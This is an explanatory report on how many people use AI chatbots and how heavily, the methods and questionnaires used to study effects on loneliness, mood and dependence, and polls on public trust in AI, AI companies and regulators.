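# Public trust in AI and the effects of heavy chatbot use on users' wellbeing

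## What is heavy chatbot use, and what could it affect?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. The same program can answer a tax question, draft a letter, write code or keep someone company. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its competitors include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. Many people now talk to a chatbot every day. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have begun to ask whether this habit makes people more or less lonely, changes their mood, or affects how much they feel in charge of their own decisions.

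### How many people use chatbots, and how often

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). These totals overlap because many people use both products, and they show little about how much anyone uses either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sent at least one message in the previous seven days as an active user.

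Surveys are more informative about frequency. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (51%) never used chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% "almost constantly". So about half of chatbot users do not use them daily, while roughly one in twelve, or something like ten million American adults, uses them almost constantly.

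Daily chatbot use varies more by age than by most other traits. Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 34% of people in their thirties and forties use chatbots daily, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but men are more likely to use them every day (27% vs. 20%), according to the full survey report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). Roughly half of Asian American adults use chatbots daily, about twice the national share.

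The differences between countries are larger still. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put use above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The gap may be closing, because OpenAI's own figures show the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia. Use has also grown quickly in richer countries. Across six countries, including Japan, Argentina and the UK, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

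### What people use them for

People mostly use chatbots to get things done. In 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. According to the summary in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

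That last figure, 1.9%, is often cited in arguments about whether chatbots matter for people's emotional lives, but it is a share of messages, which is a poor guide to the number of people involved. Someone who asks fifty questions about spreadsheets and one about a divorce adds almost nothing to that share but still counts as a person who has used a chatbot for emotional support. In Pew's survey, 10% of US adults had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five had used one for emotional support.

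The figure also depends on what the researchers count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyzes 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated to research. In that sample, "expressive" conversations, in which a user attaches a personal disclosure to a concrete request, grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's running record of how people use ChatGPT, defines its "expressing" category in nearly the opposite way, as voicing views or feelings without seeking any information or action. A message such as "I haven't slept since the funeral, can you help me write to my brother?" would count only under the first definition. If conversations were sorted by topic, it would probably be classed as writing.

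Results also depend on whose conversations are sampled. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of chat logs that users agreed to share. In that sample, self-expression reached 16.7% of conversations, while practical guidance fell to 14.7%. People who donate their logs or use a research version of a chatbot may talk to it differently from other users.

The true level of personal use is uncertain, but several sources suggest that it has grown. The work-related share of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

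All of this concerns *general-purpose assistants*, which are chatbots built for any task. *Companion chatbots*, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built or marketed for friendship, romance or role-play. A companion chatbot typically has a name and a personality, and its main purpose is conversation. Far fewer people use them. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT and 3% had used Character.AI. But some people also use general-purpose assistants for companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which studied how people's dealings with ChatGPT change over time, found that participants mostly treated it as an adviser or an assistant, and increasingly also as a companion. They treated it as a companion more readily when they spoke to it aloud. A finding about Replika users therefore may not apply to ChatGPT users in general, though it may well apply to those who treat ChatGPT as a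 friend.

### What counts as heavy

Heavy use means spending much more time with chatbots, using them much more often, or having many more conversations than the typical user. Researchers have no agreed threshold. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 21,000 people how often they used AI and compared those who used it daily, or several times a day, with those who never did. Zhao and colleagues wanted established users for their trial, so they admitted only people who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned people to chat with ChatGPT daily, and even the participants who used it most averaged under half an hour a day.

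| Study | Measure of use | Upper end or cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues, survey, 2025 | Frequency | "Every day" (5.1% of respondents) and "multiple times a day" (5.3%) |
| Pew Research Center, survey, 2026 | Frequency | "Almost constantly" (4% of adults) |
| Zhao and colleagues, trial, 2026 | Time | At least 15 minutes a day, as a condition of entry |
| Fang and colleagues, trial, 2025 | Time | Under half an hour a day, at the top of the range |

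These cutoffs classify the same people differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe each evening counts as a daily user in the study by Perlis and colleagues but could not have entered the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Someone who talks to it for twenty-five minutes every night in one sitting would be among the heaviest users in the Fang trial, yet on Pew's scale that is "about once a day", the lightest kind of daily use. Someone who spends three hours a night on a companion app uses chatbots more than anyone in the Fang trial did, so its results offer little guidance about them.

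Typical use, the baseline for judging what counts as "heavy", is also changing. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. Perlis and colleagues found that 10.3% of American adults used AI daily in spring 2025. Less than a year later, Pew found that 24% used chatbots daily. The two surveys recruited people differently and asked different questions, so the gap is a poor measure of growth. Still, a level of use that looked unusual in 2025 may be ordinary now.

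### What heavy use could affect

*Wellbeing* is how well a person feels and functions, including their mood, satisfaction with life and connection to other people. A person can do well in some of these and badly in others. For example, a nurse might sleep well and like the job but have nobody to call on a bad day. A study that finds no change in mood therefore does not rule out changes in other parts of wellbeing.

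*Loneliness* is the feeling of having less contact with others, or poorer contact, than one wants. It differs from being alone. A widower who lives by himself may be content with seeing his daughter on Sundays, while a student in a crowded hall of residence may be lonely because they have no close friend.

Two further terms describe the tie to the chatbot itself. *Emotional dependence* means needing the chatbot emotionally and feeling distress when separated from it. For example, a user might be too upset to focus on anything else when the app goes down for an evening. *Problematic use* is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life, as when someone keeps chatting until three in the morning and misses work again. The two often occur together, but someone who misses work this way may be hooked on an endless role-playing story and feel little for the chatbot.

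A person's *sense of agency* is the feeling that their actions, thoughts and decisions come from them. Someone who rereads an email they sent last week and cannot tell whether the opinion in it was theirs or ChatGPT's has lost a little of that feeling.

*Trust* is a willingness to depend on something whose behaviour one cannot fully check. A father trusts a chatbot if he asks it how much fever medicine to give a child and is ready to follow the answer. *Reliance* is actually depending on something, and it is possible without trust. For example, an accounts clerk whose employer insists on a chatbot may rely on its sums all day without trusting them.

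Zhao and colleagues describe two opposite ways that practical chatbot use, such as asking for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, could affect users' wellbeing. It may save time that people can then spend with friends, or it may replace contact with people, an effect known as *displacement*. Displacement can be direct, as when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning their mother and misses the rest of the conversation. It can also be incidental, as when a chatbot takes over work that would have involved talking to colleagues. Both kinds can happen even if the user doesn't treat the chatbot as a friend.

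### Four ways to find out

Lena, a hypothetical thirty-year-old, moved to a new city for a job last winter. She knows almost nobody there and talks to ChatGPT for forty minutes most evenings. She is lonely, and a researcher wants to know whether her loneliness is related to her chatbot use.

The cheapest method is a survey at one point in time. Lena ticks "every day" for chatbot use and scores high on loneliness, and if enough respondents resemble her, the researcher finds that heavy users are lonelier than other people. At least three explanations fit her answers. Chatting may have taken up evenings she would have spent with people. Loneliness may have come first and led her to open the app, which is *reverse causation*. Or her new job may have caused both, by taking her away from her friends and putting her in an office where everyone uses ChatGPT. This is *confounding*, in which a third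 factor drives both things the researcher is comparing.

Researchers can correct for third factors they have measured. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 34% of daily AI users had household incomes of $100,000 or more, against 18% of everyone else, and daily users were also younger and more often men. Higher income tends to go with better mood, so a difference like this can hide a link between AI use and depression as well as create one. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for income, age, education and several other traits, but could not adjust for existing psychiatric diagnoses. They write that their results are consistent with AI use worsening depression, depression increasing AI use, or neither.

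A study that follows people over months can also show the order of events. If Lena's loneliness jumped in February and her chatting only took off in April, the chatbot did not start it. Researchers can also compare the months when Lena chats more with the months when she chats less, which rules out fixed traits, such as a shy temperament, as the explanation. But something that changes during the study, such as a breakup in March, could still account for both the chatting and the loneliness. And if feeling lonely leads her to open the app within the hour, a monthly questionnaire can't show which came first.

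Random assignment keeps differences like the breakup from distorting the comparison. The researcher recruits a thousand people and flips a coin for each one to decide who will use a chatbot every day for a month. Both groups end up with about equal numbers of people as lonely as Lena and people whose partners are about to leave them, so a difference at the end that is too large for chance must come from the assignment.

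Assigning people's chatbot use makes a trial somewhat artificial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed conversations from the same trial as Fang and colleagues. Some participants received a daily prompt for a personal conversation and others a prompt on an impersonal subject, and these prompts largely determined what they talked about. Lena picks her own subjects. She also has a long-standing habit, and Zhao and colleagues object that trials which introduce people to AI can only measure its effects on new adopters. Such trials need people who don't already use chatbots. These people are becoming scarce, and they are also unusual, since six in ten of the Americans among them give lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots.

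In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers recruit people who already use a chatbot regularly and randomly assign some of them to stop for a while. If Lena is assigned to stop, the researchers see whether she spends the freed forty minutes calling somebody, watching television or lying awake.

Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 ChatGPT users, some of whom gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Participants in such a trial know they have stopped and may report what they think the researchers hope to hear. The comparison group took one day off to reduce this bias. A two-week break also cannot undo two years of use. If Lena let old friendships lapse in those years, they will not return within two weeks. Volunteers also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out anyone too attached to their chatbot to accept that offer.

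## How do researchers measure chatbot use, wellbeing and dependence?

Researchers need one number for how lonely Lena is and another for how much she uses ChatGPT, whatever study design they pick. The loneliness score almost always comes from a questionnaire. The usage figure may also come from a questionnaire, or from her account and browser records.

Psychologists developed most of the wellbeing questionnaires long before ChatGPT and have tested them on many kinds of people. Questionnaires about chatbot dependence are much newer, and researchers disagree about what they measure. The table lists the main instruments. Measures of trust and sense of agency appear later, with the findings on each.

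| Instrument | Subject | Length and range | An item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, full form | Loneliness | 20 questions, total 20–80 | How often do you feel that nobody really knows you? |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form | Loneliness | 8 statements, average 1–4 | I have nobody to turn to |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, short form | Contact with family and friends | 6 questions, average 0–5 | How many friends could you ask for help? |
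| PHQ-9 | Depressive symptoms | 9 symptoms, total 0–27 | How often have you taken little pleasure in things? |
| GAD-2 and GAD-7 | Anxiety | 2 or 7 symptoms, total 0–6 or 0–21 | How often have you been unable to stop worrying? |
| WHO-5 | Positive wellbeing | 5 statements, total 0–25, usually rescaled to 0–100 | I have woken up feeling rested |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | Wellbeing in a broad sense | 54 statements, each 1–5 | My life has a clear purpose |
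| Affective Dependence Scale, chatbot version | Emotional dependence | 5 statements, average 1–5 | I could not bear to lose the chatbot |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Problematic use | 11 statements, average 1–5 | I lose sleep because I use the chatbot too much |

### Loneliness and social contact

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness in a four-week trial using the eight-statement form of the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"). Six statements describe loneliness, such as feeling left out, and two describe its opposite, so the researchers reversed the scores on those two before averaging. The average at the start was 2.22, a little above 2 ("rarely").

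None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely", which helps when people would be embarrassed to describe themselves that way. But one of the reverse-scored statements, "I am an outgoing person", describes temperament. A shy person with close friends scores as lonelier because of it, and a month of using a chatbot is unlikely to change their answer.

On the Lubben Social Network Scale, respondents report how many relatives they have seen or heard from in the past week, how many they could talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help. They then answer the same questions about friends. Each answer is scored from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more. Because the scale measures the number of people, it can miss changes in how much time respondents spend with them. If Lena began seeing the same three friends once a month instead of every week, most of her answers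 would stay the same.

Fang and colleagues call the result "socialization", while Zhao and colleagues use the same scale to measure "social support". A fall in socialization in Fang's trial and a rise in social support in Zhao's are therefore changes in the same kind of count. Zhao and colleagues asked separately how much time participants spent socialising and how many people they dealt with in person.

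### Mood and general wellbeing

The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) covers the symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose major depression. Respondents rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms, and doctors typically use it as the threshold for referring someone for treatment. The PHQ-9 screens for depression but does not diagnose it. Several of the symptoms are physical, such as tiredness and poor sleep, so the parent of a newborn can score a few points without being depressed. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 26.5% of American adults scored 10 or more, probably including many whom a doctor would not diagnose with depression.

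The GAD questionnaires do the same for generalised anxiety disorder. Perlis and colleagues used the two-question version, on which a score of 3 out of 6 suggests the person probably has the disorder. They measured irritability separately, with five questions, because people can be irritable without being depressed or anxious.

The WHO-5, the World Health Organization's wellbeing index, uses five positive statements about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. A person with no symptoms may still score low if they take little joy in life. Researchers usually multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100, and a score below 50 is a common reason to check for depression.

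The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is much broader, with 54 statements in 18 sets of three, on subjects including life satisfaction, purpose, belonging and control over one's life. Loneliness is one of the 18, so a change in loneliness alone would barely change an average across the whole inventory. Zhao and colleagues took their measure of subjective wellbeing from the work that introduced this inventory, and measured loneliness separately with the UCLA scale.

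### Dependence and problematic use

To measure emotional dependence, Fang and colleagues took five statements from a scale about dependence on other people and replaced the person with "the chatbot". Some of the statements suit a chatbot less well than others, such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". A partner can become distant by not returning calls, but a ChatGPT user might take the statement to mean an outage, a refusal or a colder tone after an update, or might not understand it at all.

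To measure problematic use, they chose the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Sen-Chi Yu and colleagues published in 2024. The scale follows the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Its eleven statements cover constant thoughts about the chatbot, anxiety without it, failed attempts to cut down, neglected tasks, lost sleep and hiding use from others.

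After a week, participants in the trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both close to the minimum of 1, which means disagreeing with every item. On an eleven-item scale, someone would score about 1.20 by choosing the lowest answer nine times and the next one up twice. When most scores are near the minimum, a few people can produce most of a change in the average. The researchers took the first measurement at the end of week one, because nobody can depend on a newly assigned chatbot on the first day. Any dependence that formed during that week is therefore included in the baseline.

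*Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them with college or university students. Some of the studies used questionnaires adapted from scales for addiction to smartphones, computers and social media. One study of Replika users included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

The reviewers also compared what each study was meant to measure with the questions it used. Seven studies were about overreliance, meaning handing one's thinking over to AI, but only two used questions that matched, and three used questions about addictive or compulsive behaviour. One of six studies on emotional dependence had matching questions. One questionnaire gave a single score for items as different as finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, thinking of it as an intimate friend and always preferring it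 for finding information, so two people may get the same score for very different reasons.

Researchers keep adding new scales. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) adapts the twelve-item LLM-D12 and cites three other scales from 2025. The LLM-D12 scores practical dependence separately from dependence on the chatbot as a companion.

All these scales rely on what people are willing to say about themselves. One trial, covered later, measured behaviour instead, using a "goodbye" to the chatbot as a test of attachment.

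### What young adults mean by dependence

If scales of AI dependence work, people who consider themselves dependent should score high on them. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, tested this with 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Participants rated their own dependence, described it in their own words and answered items from several existing scales. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent.

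Those 74 people mostly disagreed with the scale items. Their median answer on whether losing access would be unbearable was the lowest available, the same as everyone else's. Their median was on the disagreeing side, at 2 out of 4, even for "I rely too much on AI chatbots".

Their written answers help explain the gap. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost any question, using it to save time, and letting it handle schoolwork, make decisions and sort out their feelings. Some thought their skills were fading as a result. One wrote of feeling "almost helpless" at times without a chatbot, despite knowing that they could learn without one. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so items about emptiness and longing did not cover most of what they described.

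How often people used a chatbot correlated fairly well with their self-rated dependence (0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Dependent participants typically used one several times a day, and the others several times a week. A recent increase in use also correlated with feeling dependent (0.35). Session length (0.17) and time since first use (0.21) correlated only weakly, and dependent and other participants had the same median on both. Some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours of use, and Milton and colleagues suggest that policymakers should consider frequency as well. But few of their participants wanted companionship, so the study is weak evidence about the products those laws cover.

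The low scores are also weaker evidence against the scales than they first appear. Seven items from the scales for dependence and problematic use passed the researchers' statistical tests, and these items correlated with self-rated dependence at 0.39 to 0.50. So people who felt more dependent tended to score higher, even though nearly everyone scored low. The questionnaire also mentioned that people depend harmlessly on some things, such as glasses, which may have led respondents to interpret dependence broadly. And if people call themselves dependent but deny relying too much, some of them presumably see their dependence as acceptable, whereas the scales were designed to measure something more severe.

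### Reliance or disorder?

Critics of the addiction scales worry that always needing a chatbot to be available counts as a symptom, though an accountant could say the same of spreadsheets without anyone thinking she needed treatment. In a 2025 paper, "People are not becoming 'AIholic'", Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and two colleagues questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a meaningful concept. Milton and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that criteria from substance addiction can classify ordinary chatbot use as a disorder.

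The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale can give the same score to a user who describes clear harm and a loss of control as to one who doesn't. One of its 11 statements is "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot". Rising use of a drug may be a sign of tolerance, but people may spend more time on a new tool only because they keep finding things to do with it. Suppose a student fully agrees with that statement, and also that he often opens ChatGPT without having planned to and turns to it when he feels helpless. If he fully disagrees with the other eight, his average is 2.09. A second student would get the same average if she fully agreed that she loses sleep over the chatbot, hides how much she uses it and has tried and failed to cut down, and fully disagreed with everything else.

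Dagnino and colleagues also criticise most of the scales because their criteria are copied from behavioural addictions such as gaming. Researchers therefore tend to assume that problematic AI use has the same structure instead of testing whether it does. They also note that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

Other researchers reply that some users behave as addiction theory predicts. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users posting on Reddit described grief, anger and a sense of loss. The 2026 review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but notes that they may not be clinically diagnosable. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive*, a study of undergraduates, cites an experiment in which AI tools had a higher reinforcing value than money for young adults in Bogotá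 under certain conditions. On this view, waiting for an official diagnosis would mean ignoring people who need help now.

The Replika case is good evidence that losing a chatbot can hurt, but weaker evidence of addiction, since people also grieve when a friend moves away. It also concerns only a companion chatbot. The signs the second student reported are more convincing evidence of a disorder, so a study is more useful if it reports those items separately rather than only as a single total. Addiction scales can also miss real problems. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided will get a low score if he sleeps well and feels no craving.

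### Records of use

People are poor at remembering how much they use a technology, and the wording of a question can add to the confusion. Perlis and colleagues asked how often respondents used "artificial intelligence", a term that could include a phone's voice assistant. They got nearly the same answers when they repeated the question with "generative AI" and "large language models", which suggests the wording made little difference. The answers still gave only a rough frequency of use, not the minutes spent or the number of messages sent.

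A company's usage logs record every message, but researchers have to estimate how long users spend between messages. Fang and colleagues used a method from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. If the next message in a conversation arrives within a minute, the gap counts as time spent. If it takes longer, the current message counts as 15 seconds. So if a user spends three minutes reading a reply and writing the next message, the method counts only 15 seconds.

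When OpenAI's researchers compared these estimates with the true length of voice conversations, the estimates tended to be too low. The trial's instructions required at least five minutes of chat a day, and the survey's "next" button appeared only after five minutes, yet the estimated average for participants who typed was 4.35 minutes. Some may have let the clock run while doing something else, but the method probably missed some of their chat time as well. That matters for comparisons with voice users, who averaged between five and a half and just over six minutes by the same method.

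Logs also cover only one company's product. Someone who spends hours a day on Claude but rarely uses their ChatGPT account appears in OpenAI's logs as a light user.

Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension and self-reports to check whether participants kept to a break from AI assistants. The extension, which participants installed in Chrome, blocked 36 addresses of AI assistants. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone, for messages sent during the break. It could not detect Gemini use on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants about lapses.

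Researchers could also compare what people said about their use with what the records showed. Two weeks after the experiment ended, participants who had given up AI for a fortnight reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the comparison group did. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in time was only 0.11 SD, which could be due to chance. The records came from a smaller group and covered only ChatGPT, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But participants who had been paid to give up AI may also have underreported their use because they wanted to believe they had changed.

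### Asking every day

Researchers measure experiences that can't be logged, such as how much someone enjoyed an evening, through experience sampling, which means asking people short questions repeatedly as they go about their lives. Zhao and colleagues sent participants eleven daily surveys about their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. Asking daily helps because most people can say how many others they talked to today but are more likely to guess when asked about the past fortnight.

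Some versions of the method prompt people several times a day at random moments, so they rely even less on memory. With a single daily survey, a bad evening can affect how someone describes a good morning. People also skip surveys, perhaps most often on their busiest or worst days. Asking people every night how many others they have seen may also lead them to socialise more. In a trial this should happen in both groups, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts each group's totals.

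### Using language models to read conversations

OpenAI researchers built EmoClassifiers to measure how often people's conversations with ChatGPT contain signs of emotional attachment, without having staff read them. Each of the 25 classifiers consists of a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. One question is whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie".

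The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of them detects what it checks for, the related narrower classifiers run. Twelve of the narrower classifiers look at the user's messages, six at the chatbot's and two at exchanges between them. Most conversations contain little emotion and never reach the second stage, which made it practical to run the system on more than 3 million conversations.

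Some of the definitions are loose. The classifier for distress when the chatbot is unavailable also covers frustration at delays or at the chatbot's failure to serve the user's purpose, so someone angry about a spreadsheet error might register as dependent. "Thank you for being here" counts as affectionate language, though it may only be politeness. The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and acknowledge that it can misclassify messages. They use the results to describe broad patterns, not to judge individual conversations.

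Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. In most of the trial's analyses, one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, a conversation of five messages has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and one of a hundred messages has about a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they wrote like everyone else.

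The researchers tested a correction for this. Instead of marking a long conversation as simply flagged or not, they calculated how likely a random sample of its messages would be to include a flagged one. For a conversation of N messages, m of them flagged, and a sample of K, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flagged message in a hundred and a sample of ten, the score is 0.1 instead of 1. After this correction the heaviest users in the trial scored relatively lower than before, but the overall pattern stayed similar. The correction therefore accounts for part of the difference between heavy and light users, and probably not all of it.

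Classifier results also roughly agree with what users say. Among about 400 people who had answered a survey and chatted mostly in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often. Some of that agreement is built in, because the classifier for relieving loneliness counts calling the chatbot a friend as a sign. Several classifiers also examine only the chatbot's side of the conversation, so a change in the model's personality can raise the scores even if users' behavior doesn't change.

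### How small is a small effect?

Researchers often report effects in standard deviation (SD) units, which allow comparisons between questionnaires but are hard to picture. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with one day without it. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start had an SD of 0.77 points on the scale from 1 to 4. Putting the two together gives a sense of size, although they come from different trials:

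0.10 × 0.77 ≈ 0.08 points.

That adds up to about 0.6 of a point across the eight statements of the short form. The same difference would result if six in ten people changed one answer by one step, say from "often" to "sometimes", and nobody changed anything else.

Another way to picture an effect size is to draw one person at random from each group. With no effect, the person from the better-off group would be the less lonely of the two half the time. With an effect of 0.10 SD, this happens about 53% of the time. That figure comes from dividing 0.10 by the square root of 2, because the gap between two random people varies more than one person's score does. The result is 0.07, and 52.8% of a normal curve lies below that point. An effect of 0.2 SD, which researchers conventionally call small, gives 56%, and one of 0.5 SD gives 64%.

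An average drop in loneliness of 0.10 SD can also include large individual changes. Everyone might have become very slightly less lonely, or one person in ten might have improved by a full SD while the other nine stayed the same. Even if everyone improved equally, there would be fewer very lonely people. About 15.9% of people normally score more than one SD above the average for loneliness, and a shift of 0.10 SD would cut that to 13.6%, or roughly two fewer people in every hundred.

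The symbol β can stand for coefficients in different units. Zhao and colleagues give theirs in standard deviations (SDs). Fang and colleagues standardised daily minutes of use but left loneliness in scale points, so their coefficient of 0.03 means that people who used the chatbot one SD longer per day ended up 0.03 points lonelier, which is about 0.04 SD. PHQ-9 scores in the survey by Perlis and colleagues had an SD of 6.7, so an effect of 0.10 SD would be about two-thirds of a point out of 27.

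## How much does the public trust AI, and does trust go with heavier use?

Trusting something means being willing to depend on it, so pollsters who ask about trust should specify what people might be depending on. Someone may follow ChatGPT's advice on a wine stain but doubt that OpenAI will keep their chats private or that Congress would make it, and expect AI to be bad for the country. If a pollster asks whether they trust AI, their answer depends on which of these comes to mind.

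Trust also differs from *perceived trustworthiness*, a judgment about how accurate or honest something is. A driver may believe her satnav is nearly always right and still refuse to follow it down an unlit track at night. A poll that asks whether chatbots give accurate answers measures perceived trustworthiness, while one that asks whether people would act on an answer without checking it comes closer to measuring trust.

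### Trust in the answers

In one of the largest cross-country surveys, Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to question more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

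The survey covered AI in general, not only chatbots, and is now almost two years old. Some newer surveys are narrower. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). If both figures describe the same users, at least half of them rely on AI-generated news, at least to learn what happened that day, without saying they trust it or regularly checking it.

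Familiarity also affects trust. In its 2025 survey of six countries, the Reuters Institute found that trust was concentrated among the big brands, with ChatGPT the most trusted. A low trust figure for a less famous chatbot may only mean that few people have tried it.

### Trust in companies and governments

Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 59% of Americans had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In Britain, about three in five people say they aren't fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

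The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust each AI brand "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). One respondent may take that to mean giving correct answers, and another may think of privacy, layoffs or the founder's politics. The question is more useful for tracking a brand from month to month than for learning whether people believe what its chatbot tells them.

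Gottfried and colleagues found that even more Americans, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so the answers probably reflect trust in whoever is in office as much as views about regulating AI.

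In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults about politicians' handling of AI. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of it, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that summer, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% too much. These views are consistent, since people can want stricter regulation because they think the government is handling AI poorly.

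These figures are American, and opinion differs elsewhere. People in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### AI's effect on society, and how wording moves the figures

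In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gottfried and colleagues asked in February how AI would affect society over the next 20 years, and only 40% expected a negative effect, while 16% expected a positive one. The two questions were asked at different times and also measure different things, because someone can expect AI to do as much good as harm and still feel more worried than excited.

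Other changes of wording matter less. In February and March, Annenberg surveyed people about AI's impact on the United States over 10 years instead of 20, and 42% expected it to be negative and 17% positive. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked people about AI's effect on them personally, the gap was smaller, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

People's views of AI depend most on the area in question, so a figure for one area doesn't show what Americans think of AI overall. In the two Annenberg surveys, which covered 13 areas, 57% of adults expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected it to be good and 69% expected it to be bad. For mental health and wellbeing, 17% expected a positive impact and 48% a negative one.

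The answer options a poll offers also matter. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the pace of AI, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll seven months later, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, which leaves almost nobody unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" fell from 75% to 65%. Perhaps Americans worried less about the pace by September, or perhaps people who would have chosen "not sure" picked "about right" instead. AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI in the United States, so the two polls can't show which explanation is right.

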